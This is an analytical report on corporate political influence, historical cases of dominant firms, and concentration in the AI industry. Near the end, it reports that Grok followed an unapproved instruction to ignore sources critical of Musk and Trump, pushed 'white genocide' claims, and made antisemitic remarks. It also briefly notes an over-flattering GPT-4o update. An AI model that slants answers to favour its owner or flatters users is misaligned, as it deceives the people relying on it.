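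Comments from independent organisations can help officials judge whether a company is telling the truth. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) examined what happens when the company has given money to one of those organisations, by linking donations from corporate foundations to comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016. Such donations are legal but hard to trace, so officials may not know about them.

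According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, a recent grant of at least $5,000 made a non-profit 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as its donor. The non-profit's comments also tended to be worded more like the donor's. An earlier version of the study reported that when a company's recent grantees also commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comments.

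A company might fund groups that already share its interests. Bertrand and colleagues adjusted for this, but they could not assign grants at random. Similar wording is an imperfect measure of success, because an agency may discuss a company's argument at length before rejecting it. Still, if the grants prompt the comments, a company with many grantees can make its position look like a consensus.

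Few studies connect access to politicians with the content of rules. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, comes closest. It found that groups lobbying an agency succeeded more often when they had more members of Congress on their side, and that those members disproportionately supported coalitions led by private interests such as businesses. But legislators may prefer to join campaigns that are already likely to win, so their support may not explain the success.

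### When resources fail to predict who wins

Other research finds that money has little effect on policy. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder reviewed earlier studies of campaign contributions. Kalla and Broockman report that over 75% of the research in that review was inconclusive or pointed the other way. Ansolabehere and his co-authors argued that contributions are mostly a form of political participation. Individuals give most of the money because they care about politics, much as they might support a charity.

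Where no effect was found, contributions may have had none, but donors' choice of recipients could also be hiding one. If a company gives mainly to legislators who are inclined to vote against it and persuades some of them, its recipients may still support it no more often than other legislators do. Someone comparing the two groups would conclude that the money had achieved nothing. The review also concerns contributions, which are a small part of what companies spend on politics. In the merger study, 90% of the companies that both lobbied and made contributions spent more on lobbying.

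Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that about 60% of lobbying campaigns to change policy failed. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. The main obstacle was the difficulty of changing any existing policy, a result that Groll and O'Halloran also emphasise in their review of the field.

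This is strong evidence against the idea that the richest side usually gets its way. Becker's theory may explain part of the result, because resources will predict little if both sides have plenty of them. But a bias towards existing policy helps a company that is content with current law, including one that wants a new technology to stay unregulated. Existing policy may also reflect earlier lobbying, which a study of current campaigns would miss.

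Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) reports on research into which groups policy historians credited with major changes in US policy. The historians often credited advocacy groups that claimed to represent the public, even though businesses and trade associations were far more numerous. They also reported no increase in the overall influence of interest groups, despite a large rise in the number of groups since the 1960s. However, historians of major reforms have less reason to write about failed bills or little-noticed exemptions, where companies may do better.

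These findings don't necessarily contradict the research on rulemaking, because business influence may be greatest when few other people are paying attention. Several groups often contested the issues Baumgartner studied, whereas many federal rules are technical and attract little attention from anyone except the companies they affect.

### Why companies spend so little

Companies spend little on lobbying, which is puzzling if political influence is so valuable. In the merger study, 84% of companies never lobbied. Those that merged with another company in the sample spent an average of about 0.01% of their revenue on lobbying. After a merger, lobbying spending rose by an average of $140,000 a year, less than half the roughly $349,000 in annual revenue that Blanes i Vidal and colleagues attribute to one former congressional aide.

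Some political spending doesn't appear in the records. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 6.3% of charitable giving by large US companies may be politically motivated. That is 2.5 times what the companies give through PACs and 35% of what they spend on federal lobbying. The estimate is uncertain because the researchers inferred motives from the pattern of donations. Even if it is right, adding political charity and PAC contributions to lobbying would raise the total only from 0.01% of revenue to about 0.015%.

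Kalla and Broockman point out that legislators might also help a donor in the hope of a future contribution, or to stop the donor from supporting an opponent. A wealthy company could benefit from this without giving much.

Low spending could mean either that lobbying rarely works or that it works very cheaply, so a small lobbying budget doesn't show whether a company has much influence. In the previous section's worked example, a monopoly spends nothing when a decision is too hard to influence, but its spending also falls from 21.6 to 9 when the difficulty falls from 10 to 1.

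Low spending suggests that large companies don't expect to gain much by spending more. If another $1 million of lobbying reliably brought in $10 million, they would presumably spend it. But the money they already spend could still make a large difference.

The link from mergers to lobbying has the best support, since it appears with two different methods in a large sample. There is also good evidence that money and connections help people reach important officials, though it comes from a small experiment and a limited group of lobbyists. The link from access to policy is much less certain. Companies seem to influence the details of rules, but resources are a poor predictor of who wins larger political fights. None of these studies follows the same company from a merger to more lobbying to a rule that would otherwise have been different. They also don't isolate companies as dominant as the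 claim about AI describes. Such companies have been rare, so historical cases are probably better evidence about them than statistics.

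## Four historical cases of companies with legal, market and cultural power

The East India Company, the Bell telephone system, the US tobacco industry and the aircraft maker Boeing each had some of the legal, market and cultural power that critics fear one AI company could acquire. They differ in which of the three kinds of power they had, which check failed, what harm followed, and what brought them back under control. Bell probably came closest to having all three, but it did far less harm than the others.

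### The East India Company

London merchants founded the East India Company in 1600 to trade in the Indian Ocean. It became a ruling power in Bengal after its army won the Battle of Plassey in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the province's taxes. In a Bloomberg column, Gautam Mukunda calls it a corporation that was also a sovereign. It minted coins, ran courts and had an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's. Its soldiers swore loyalty to the company, not the Crown.

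In Bengal, the company had little need to influence the law because it could increasingly make the law itself. The people it taxed couldn't take their business elsewhere. The main outside check was Parliament in London, where Bengalis had no vote. According to Mukunda, nearly a quarter of the House of Commons in the 1770s owned shares in the company or received payments from it.

Drought and crop failure brought famine to Bengal in 1769 and 1770. The East India Company collected the taxes, but the Mughal governor was still responsible for civil administration, so the company didn't have to look after the people it taxed. Mukunda writes that the company raised taxes during the famine. Between one and ten million of the region's roughly 30 million people died. Many would have died under any ruler, and nobody knows how many deaths the taxes caused.

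Parliament began to take control when the company ran into financial trouble. Its shares fell from £284 in 1769 to £122 in 1784, and it needed the government's help to survive. The Regulating Act of 1773 gave the governor of Bengal some authority over the company's other territories and set up a royal court in Calcutta. The act didn't work well, so in 1784 Pitt's India Act created a Board of Control, through which ministers supervised the company's rule in India. The company kept governing until 1858, which was 93 years after the tax grant. The British government then took over its lands and army, following the Indian rebellion of 1857.

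Parliament passed the first of these laws in the same decade that so many of its members owned shares in the company. Their shareholdings may have delayed regulation but didn't prevent it, and some shareholders may have wanted the government to rescue their investment. The shareholdings gave the company a means of influence, but they don't by themselves meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof for capture.

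The company's cultural influence in Britain was also limited. People mocked its newly rich officials as "nabobs", and in 1787 the House of Commons impeached Warren Hastings, its former governor-general, though the House of Lords acquitted him eight years later. Financial weakness and public hostility made it easier for Parliament to act against the company. But Parliament acted for Britain, and Indians still couldn't remove their ruler after the Crown replaced the company in 1858.

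### The Bell System

American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T) and its subsidiaries, known together as the Bell System, ran most of the US telephone network for much of the twentieth century. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that in 1956 the Bell System owned or controlled 98% of the facilities for long-distance calls and 85% of those for local calls. Its operating companies bought all their equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric, which had over 90% of the equipment market. A rival with a better telephone would have struggled to sell it because the main customer owned a competing supplier.

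Bell was a regulated monopoly. Regulators limited what it could charge, but they also enforced many of its terms. One term prohibited customers from attaching any device that AT&T hadn't supplied. AT&T applied it even to the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that other people in the room couldn't overhear a call. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sided with AT&T, but a federal appeals court overturned its decision in 1956. In 1968 the FCC ruled that customers could attach the Carterfone, which connected two-way radios to the telephone network, and other devices that didn't harm the network.

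Meanwhile, the Justice Department had filed an antitrust suit in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T, split Western Electric into three competing companies, and make AT&T buy its equipment through competitive bidding. The Department of Defense considered Bell vital to national defence and lobbied hard against a break-up. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree (a court-enforced settlement) that left the company whole but required Bell to license its existing patents free of charge and stay out of other industries. One part of the government had protected the company from another, but this doesn't prove capture, because military officials had their own reasons for wanting Bell intact.

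The decree made 7,820 patents freely available, about 1.3% of all US patents then in force. To measure the effect, Watzinger and colleagues counted how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. In the journal version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) describe comparing these citations with citations to exactly matched patents that Bell didn't own. If citations to both groups would have followed the same path without the decree, the difference between them is the effect of free licensing.

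According to the working paper, other companies' citations of Bell's patents rose by 17%, or about 1,000 in total, in the first five years after the decree. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6% among large, old companies, which fits the idea that small companies find it harder to negotiate licences. Bell built less on its own patents after the decree, but the gain elsewhere was larger. The researchers found that the increase wasn't explained by inventors merely citing Bell's patents in place of others.

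However, there was no increase in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. About 42% of Bell's patents were in that field, and competitors could now use them, but the Bell operating companies still refused to connect telephones that Western Electric hadn't made. Free access to a dominant company's technology was of little use to competitors while the company still controlled access to customers.

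Bell's inventions also spread for reasons other than the decree. In 1952 AT&T began licensing the transistor, the electronic switch on which modern computers depend, and held symposia to teach other companies about it. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger found in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* that use of the transistor then spread dramatically, and that a later cut in royalties had no further effect. According to PBS's *Deciding to Share*, while the antitrust case was still open, Bell Labs president Mervin Kelly wanted to show that Bell shared its inventions willingly. He also thought other laboratories would help improve the transistor. The threat of a break-up may therefore have led the company to share the transistor before any court required it to, but ordinary self-interest may also have played a part.

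Bell's size had benefits. Bell Labs, its research company, employed 6,000 people in 1950, and its scientists are credited with the transistor, information theory, the solar cell and the laser. AT&T could afford basic research because it expected some part of such a large business to find a use for the results. By 1980 more than nine in ten American households had a telephone, although smaller companies had built part of the network. But 58% of Bell's patents were mainly useful outside telecommunications, and without the antitrust case, other industries might have waited longer or paid more to use them.

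The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974. Under a 1982 settlement, the company gave up its local telephone companies on 1 January 1984, 35 years after the first suit.

### The US tobacco industry

The cigarette companies set out to influence what people believed about their product. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, two surgeons linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and a landmark article confirmed the link in 1950. In December 1953 the heads of the largest US tobacco companies met John W. Hill, who ran a leading public relations firm. Hill persuaded them to fund science instead of avoiding it. In 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which supported sceptics of the link and tried to reassure smokers.

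*Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (Brandt, 2012) describes this as a deliberate effort to create a scientific controversy by giving academics financial ties to the tobacco industry. The companies didn't have to win the argument, because as long as it seemed unresolved, officials had a reason to wait and smokers had a reason not to quit.

Starting in the 1970s, the industry used the same approach against research on second-hand smoke. Of 272 newspaper and magazine articles published about this research between 1981 and 1994, 168 concluded that it was controversial. The European Environment Agency notes that sponsoring, publishing and criticising research is expensive, so companies are more likely than public health groups to be able to afford it on a large scale.

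Several studies have compared industry-funded work with other research:

- *Sponsored symposia on environmental tobacco smoke* (1994) compared articles from symposia about second-hand smoke with articles in ordinary journals. The symposium articles agreed with the industry's position 46% of the time, and the journal articles 20% of the time. Only 22% of the symposium articles disclosed who had funded them, compared with 60% of the journal articles.
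- Tobacco in Australia's *The mechanisms of influence* describes a 2017 review of tobacco papers in a toxicology journal. Among papers with industry-affiliated authors, 76% reached conclusions that served the industry and none reached unfavourable ones.

These differences don't prove that money changed anyone's mind, since companies may have chosen scientists who already agreed with them. But there is direct evidence in one case. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* describes a review article that the tobacco company Philip Morris commissioned. The author at first concluded that second-hand smoke was an independent risk factor for sudden infant death. Company executives encouraged him to change this, and the final version called the role of second-hand smoke "less well established". He disclosed the funding but not how far the company had shaped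 the text. By 2004, other medical publications had cited the review at least 19 times.

The industry also worked to influence the law. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 1989 planning document for a major British-based company shows that tobacco companies knew voluntary agreements on marketing and labelling didn't work. They promoted these agreements to prevent binding rules and gain access to governments. *Our Reach Is Wide by Any Corporate Standard* (Tesler and Malone, 2010) describes how the two largest US companies, Philip Morris and RJ Reynolds, helped defeat President Clinton's health plan. In *The Creation of Industry Front Groups*, Apollonio and Bero (2007) found that RJ Reynolds created a coalition called Get Government Off Our Back in 1994 to fight federal regulation of tobacco. Keeping its role secret helped RJ Reynolds win support from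 legislators and the public, which suggests that the company's name had become a liability.

*Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* describes how the US National Cancer Institute asked tobacco companies to join the group planning its work on less hazardous cigarettes. The institute lacked the companies' knowledge of the product, assumed they wanted safer cigarettes, and would need them to apply any results.

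The campaign delayed action on tobacco, which kills many of its users. It is hard to estimate how many deaths the delay caused, because many people addicted to nicotine would have kept smoking even with better information.

Scientists had identified the danger early, but the tobacco companies faced no serious penalty until the courts acted. *Applying a Commercial Determinants of Health Lens* explains that lawsuits in the 1990s forced companies to release internal documents, which badly damaged their credibility. In 1998 the largest companies reached a settlement with 46 states, agreeing to limit their marketing and pay more than $200 billion over 25 years. The settlement also dissolved three industry research bodies, including the one founded 44 years earlier, in 1954. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, a 2006 court ruling barred US companies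 from re-creating them. *Tobacco in Australia* lists several scientific journals, including the *BMJ*, that now refuse to publish industry-funded work.

### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the most detailed account of Boeing's relationship with its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation.

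The FAA allows some Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, to check on its behalf that the company's aircraft meet federal rules. Boeing still pays them. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they felt undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered a new piece of software known as MCAS, which automatically pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had added it because the MAX's larger engines made the plane less stable in some conditions. The committee traced how information about it failed to reach the FAA and pilots:

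1. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
2. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They worried that calling it new could lead to more certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative agreed to the plan.
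3. In 2015 an authorised representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could trigger the software by mistake. Boeing still delivered the plane with MCAS relying on one sensor.
4. In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a more powerful version. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who gave permission didn't learn about the redesign until after the first crash.

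The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

The committee's staff blamed regulatory capture, but much of their evidence shows Boeing withholding information. A regulator that has been misled can make a bad decision without favouring the company. Two other findings are better evidence of capture. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, including over lightning protection on a different aircraft, the 787. And in a draft internal survey, many FAA safety staff thought their leaders cared too much about the industry's business goals, which resembles cultural capture. Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification followed the rules, which would mean that the rules left too much to the company.

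Boeing's market power was limited because Airbus had a competing plane, the A320neo. The committee found that this competition put Boeing under great pressure to cut costs and keep to its schedule. In 2012, for example, Boeing cut 2,000 hours of work from one part of its electronics testing. Airlines could have bought from Airbus instead, but they couldn't consider a danger that Boeing hadn't told them about.

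China, the European Union and Canada grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the FAA did. The FAA grounded it on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and 135 days after the first. Boeing's close relationship with the FAA couldn't keep the plane flying in other countries. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information and gives the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, but the FAA can still delegate work to them.

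### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Levers held | Check that failed | Harm | What restored control | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | Law and market in Bengal; limited cultural influence in Britain | Parliament, where many members had a financial interest | Higher taxes during a famine that killed one to ten million people | Financial trouble, the Acts of 1773 and 1784, and a rebellion | 8 years from the tax grant to the first Act; 93 to the end of company rule |
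| Bell System | All three, but with regulated prices | FCC, which upheld Bell's ban on outside devices | Less innovation in telephone equipment | Courts, the FCC and two antitrust suits | 35 years from the first suit to the break-up |
| US tobacco | Law and culture, through several companies acting together; addicted customers | Scientific warnings to officials and smokers | Delayed action on smoking | Lawsuits, released documents and the 1998 settlement | 44 years from the founding of the research committee |
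| Boeing | Influence over certification; a market shared with Airbus | FAA, which relied on Boeing employees | 346 deaths | Foreign regulators, the FAA and Congress | 2 years from certification to grounding; nearly 4 to the new law |

In all four cases, someone outside the company eventually corrected it. This counts against the strongest version of the claim, that a company with legal, market and cultural power faces no checks at all. Each company had influence over some institutions but not others. The tobacco companies, for example, had allies in the federal government but still lost to state governments and the courts.

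The corrections came late, though, and usually after great harm. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, note that safety rules have often followed disasters, such as the birth defects caused by the drug thalidomide in the 1960s. How quickly a correction comes may depend as much on how visible the harm is as on the company's power. Two crashes of the same new aircraft model were highly visible. Smoking kills people one at a time, decades later, and keeping a telephone off the market had no obvious victims.

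### What four bad outcomes can prove

These cases are well known because something went wrong. They can show how a powerful company might escape control, but not how often this happens or whether less powerful companies behave better.

Suppose that 40 companies have held great power over law, market and culture, and that 8 of them caused serious harm, compared with 20 of 400 less powerful companies. Serious harm would then be four times as common among the powerful companies, at 20% compared with 5%. But if 80 of the 400 had caused serious harm, the rate would be 20% in both groups. The four worst powerful companies would have the same histories in both cases, so studying only those four can't show whether powerful companies cause serious harm more often.

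In his column, Mukunda uses a single case, the East India Company, to warn that a company with a monopoly on AI could become the most powerful in history. The case shows that a company can govern millions of people and have influence in the legislature meant to supervise it. It provides little evidence about how likely a company without territory or an army is to do the same, and Mukunda accepts that no AI company has an army of a quarter of a million people.

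The other cases don't fit the claim about a single company very well either. The tobacco companies acted together as an industry. As the worked example of lobbying showed, companies that cooperate through a trade association can have as much influence as a monopoly. The sugar industry set up its own research foundation in 1943, and the tobacco companies later hired that foundation's first scientific director. Both industries influenced science without one company controlling the market. Boeing's case shows that having a rival doesn't guarantee safety, but we can't tell from it whether Boeing would have been more or less careful as a monopoly.

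Bell is the best match of the four. It held back innovation in telephone equipment, but it also produced some of the twentieth century's most important inventions. Its example may still be too reassuring, because regulators limited its prices, the Justice Department took it to court twice, and the 1956 decree kept it out of other industries. A company with the same legal, market and cultural power but without these constraints might have behaved much worse.

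Looking only at exposed cases also creates a bias in the opposite direction, by making outside correction seem more reliable than it is. Historians know a great deal about tobacco because lawsuits forced the companies to release their documents. A company that successfully hid similar conduct would be missing from any list of famous scandals.

A fair sample would select companies by their power, whether or not they caused harm. Researchers could list every company that held, for example, more than 70% of the market for an essential product for at least ten years, then record how much influence each had over law and culture. The list would include companies with less notorious histories, such as Alcoa, which once made nearly all new aluminium in the United States, and IBM, which dominated mainframe computers. Researchers would also need to compare each company with less powerful ones in the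 same or a similar industry. Otherwise, they could mistake the dangers of flying or smoking for effects of concentrated power.

The people who rate a company's harm should not know how other raters scored its power, or they may find the harm they expect. They should also record benefits and check that the company gained its power before the harm began. To measure how well outside correction works, they would need to know when someone could first have discovered the problem and when it stopped.

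Even this would leave a lot of uncertainty, because few companies have ever been so dominant. If researchers found 30 of them and 6 had caused serious harm, the observed rate would be 20%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 8% to 39%.

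## How concentrated the AI market is, and who holds all three levers

The claim assumes that one company could come to dominate the AI market. How close the industry is to this varies between its parts. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. In the paper's example, the application is ChatGPT, which relied on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. The model ran in Microsoft's data centres on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC made.

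### Chips and cloud computing

Chips are the most concentrated layer. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train and run large models, TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features.

Even so, Nvidia has to deal with powerful customers. Four or five companies account for about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the industry. Some of these customers also design their own chips. Epoch AI found that Google owned more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPU chips. These customers have what Galbraith called countervailing power, although it protects other very large companies more than it protects the public.

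Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI bases these figures on chip purchases it can trace, so they leave out some buyers. It estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had about 20% to 30% between them. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of theirs from companies that also compete with them.

The market for renting computing power is becoming more concentrated too, but slowly. Amazon, Microsoft and Google received 63% of business spending on cloud services in the third quarter of 2025, up from 61% two years earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, which also uses Synergy's data, puts their share at 67% in the second quarter of 2026, though the 63% and 67% figures may not cover exactly the same services.

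Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* gives Amazon 28%, Microsoft 21% and Google 14% for the last quarter of 2025, and the squares of these shares add up to 1,421. If no other provider had more than 5%, the whole cloud market scored at most about 1,600, a little below the 1,800 above which US authorities consider a market highly concentrated.

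The index doesn't measure how hard it is to leave a provider, though. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* points out that a customer may have adapted its data, security and staff training to one company's services, which would make switching expensive however many alternatives there were.

### Frontier models

There is much more competition between models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from over 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 other models took the lead and kept it for a median of about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI.

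These figures make the leading companies look less secure than they were, because they include cases in which a company's new model overtook its older one. OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead in September 2024 and kept it for 96 days, until OpenAI released o1, which led for another 98. OpenAI therefore led for 194 days in a row. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times, but that count includes changes between models from the same company. OpenAI held five of the six longest leads.

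A lead on the index can also be too small to matter. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, but the confidence interval for each was more than ten points wide. A real lead can also be missing from public rankings if a company keeps its best model to itself or offers it only to selected partners, as Anthropic did in April 2026.

Customers can also choose an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The gap can be longer on particular tasks. *Epoch AI's Open-weight models* reports a gap of about seven months on a test about assembling IKEA furniture.

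Although companies compete for the lead, every model that led the index from 2023 onwards came from the United States, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. A government outside the US that dislikes how the leading companies behave may therefore have no domestic alternative.

### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

An industry is a natural monopoly if one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. For two companies, the condition is C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where Q₁ and Q₂ are the quantities each would produce and C is the cost of producing a given quantity. Competition in such an industry tends not to last, because the largest company can charge less than its rivals and still make a profit.

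Narechania has argued that machine learning has this character, because training a model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap. A popular model would also collect more data from its users' conversations, which would help improve it and attract still more users. He and Sitaraman describe the AI industry as an oligopoly, dominated by a few companies. They propose that governments use tools from antimonopoly law, such as stopping a company from owning several layers, requiring it to treat customers equally and make its products work with those of its rivals, and setting up public alternatives. They want governments to act early, because waiting would give companies time to secure their position in politics as well as in the market.

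In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) think this misreads the market for models. They acknowledge that training is expensive but argue that its cost is small compared with the size of the market. They estimate that GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion to train, and that OpenAI spends about $5 billion a year running its models and had more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025.

We can use their figures to see how many companies the market could support. If one company served everyone, it would spend $6 billion. If two companies split the customers, they would spend $7 billion, because each would have to train a model of its own. By the strict definition, then, this is a natural monopoly. But the duplication wastes only $1 billion, and if prices stayed the same, up to eight companies could cover their costs:

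8 × $1 billion + $5 billion = $13 billion

If training cost $4 billion instead, the market could support only two companies. The number of companies therefore depends on whether revenue grows faster than the cost of keeping up.

That cost is probably much more than $1 billion. Goldstein and Salib attribute the leading developers' large losses mainly to spending on research and growth. But a company that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep paying for research whether it has one customer or a billion, so research is a fixed cost too. The market may therefore support far fewer than eight companies.

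Their stronger argument is that a rival doesn't have to match the leader's spending. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years. It also takes a huge increase in computing power to make a model noticeably better, so a company with much less computing power can still come close. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model for just over $5 million. V3 was far better than GPT-4, which had cost over $100 million. DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research that made V3 possible, but its competitors could use much of that research without paying for it.

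Goldstein and Salib also doubt that data from users matters much any more. Developers now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and its developer strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This depends more on engineers who can design good problems than on having millions of users. Training too heavily on what users like can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

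Prices also partly support Goldstein and Salib's view. OpenAI initially charged $10 per million input tokens (pieces of text sent to the model) for o3, but $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 in August 2025. Goldstein and Salib even think a little market power may be useful because it rewards companies that make discoveries. They would leave the market alone for now, but they support regulation to deal with the dangers of AI itself.

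The two sides disagree partly because they study different things. Goldstein and Salib consider only AI models. They agree that chips and cloud computing look more concentrated, and they deliberately leave out the effects of one company operating in several layers. Narechania and Sitaraman focus mainly on those effects. Both sides could be right if many developers compete with one another but depend on the same few suppliers.

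They do disagree about three facts:

- Goldstein and Salib believe that open-weight models limit what the leaders can charge, whereas Narechania and Sitaraman consider them an imperfect substitute. A delay of four months supports Goldstein and Salib for everyday uses. It is less reassuring for tasks such as defending against cyberattacks, where a slightly better model may be worth much more.
- They disagree about whether a large number of users still helps a company to improve its models. Only the developers have the data that would settle this.
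- Narechania and Sitaraman consider the basic structure of the industry stable enough to regulate, but Goldstein and Salib expect falling costs to keep changing it.

So far, the market for models looks more like Goldstein and Salib's description. Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and it had far more money and computing power than any start-up. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it anyway, but they needed a great deal of capital to stay ahead. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it was raising $110 billion, and Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion. A new competitor may be able to copy last year's models cheaply, but few could raise enough to compete for the lead.

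### Shared investors and bundled agents

Much of this capital comes from suppliers. Amazon and Nvidia, which sell computing power or chips to AI developers, both took part in OpenAI's round, and Amazon has also invested in Anthropic. Goldstein and Salib see nothing unusual in this, because new companies often get their money from older ones, and none of these investors owns OpenAI or Anthropic outright.

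An investor can weaken a check without full control. For example, a cloud provider that owns part of two rival developers has less to gain when one takes customers from the other. Such investments also make demand harder to judge. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer that spends $8 billion of it on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker can report $8 billion in sales even if the developer has earned nothing from its own customers. Asianet Newsable quotes Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy institute, as saying that such arrangements are not necessarily fraud but are a poor basis for a resilient industry.

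Developers also need to reach people, which companies with billions of existing users can do cheaply. Google includes its Gemini assistant with Android and its search engine, Meta includes Muse with WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft includes Copilot with Office. Von Thun, who directs the European branch of an institute that campaigns against monopolies, argues that this bundling gives their personal agents an unfair advantage. He also accuses these companies of restricting rival agents' access to their platforms and of buying potential competitors.

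Agents are harder to leave than chatbots, so a company that gains users by putting its agent on their phones could keep them even after a better one appears. The data an agent collects about a person could lock that person in, even if Goldstein and Salib are right that such data does little to improve models. The company could then charge shops a commission on everything the agent buys, and users might never find out that their purchases were being steered to the shops that paid most.

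None of this has happened on a large scale yet. Von Thun accepts that the market for agents is still competitive, since OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX also offer them. ChatGPT reached 900 million weekly users by February 2026 without an operating system or social network of its own, so distribution isn't decisive. Rules that let people move their preferences and history from one agent to another would probably do the most to keep the market open.

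### Elon Musk's companies

No AI developer dominates every layer, but Elon Musk's companies and Google each have some legal, market and cultural power. Musk bought the social network Twitter in October 2022, renamed it X, and founded the AI company xAI in 2023. xAI bought X in March 2025, and Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Musk therefore controls a social network, Grok, the chatbot that answers questions on it, and a company that the US government relies on to launch satellites and astronauts.

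Musk's market power comes more from rockets than from AI. xAI has competed at the frontier, but it has none of the six longest leads on Epoch's index, and anyone who dislikes Grok can easily use another chatbot.

Elon Musk has had unusually direct legal influence. After spending more than $250 million to help elect Donald Trump in 2024, he led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House project to cut federal spending and staff, until the end of May 2025. Some of the agencies it cut regulated his businesses. In February 2025, DOGE employees moved into the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees payment services like those X was planning, and Musk posted "CFPB RIP". This was a clear conflict of interest. But Carpenter and Moss's standard also requires evidence that he sought the cuts to benefit his companies, and many Republicans had wanted to abolish the bureau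 for years.

Musk's influence in government depended heavily on his alliance with Trump, though the government also relied on SpaceX. In June 2025 Musk attacked Trump's budget bill, which Congress passed anyway. Trump suggested cancelling the government's contracts with Musk's companies, and Musk replied that SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts, but withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials then reviewed SpaceX's contracts and decided that most were too important to cancel. Musk has since gone back to funding candidates, including in the 2026 elections.

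X gives Musk a large audience, and Grok gives him a way to influence the answers people get to their questions. Several episodes show how easily a developer can change those answers:

| Date | What Grok did | Explanation from xAI or Musk | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Followed an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation | An employee had added the instruction without approval | xAI removed the instruction |
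| May 2025 | Brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, which Musk had often discussed, in replies about other subjects | Someone had made an unauthorised change to its instructions | xAI began publishing Grok's instructions |
| July 2025 | Praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks | A code change had made it imitate extremist posts on X | xAI removed the code and apologised |
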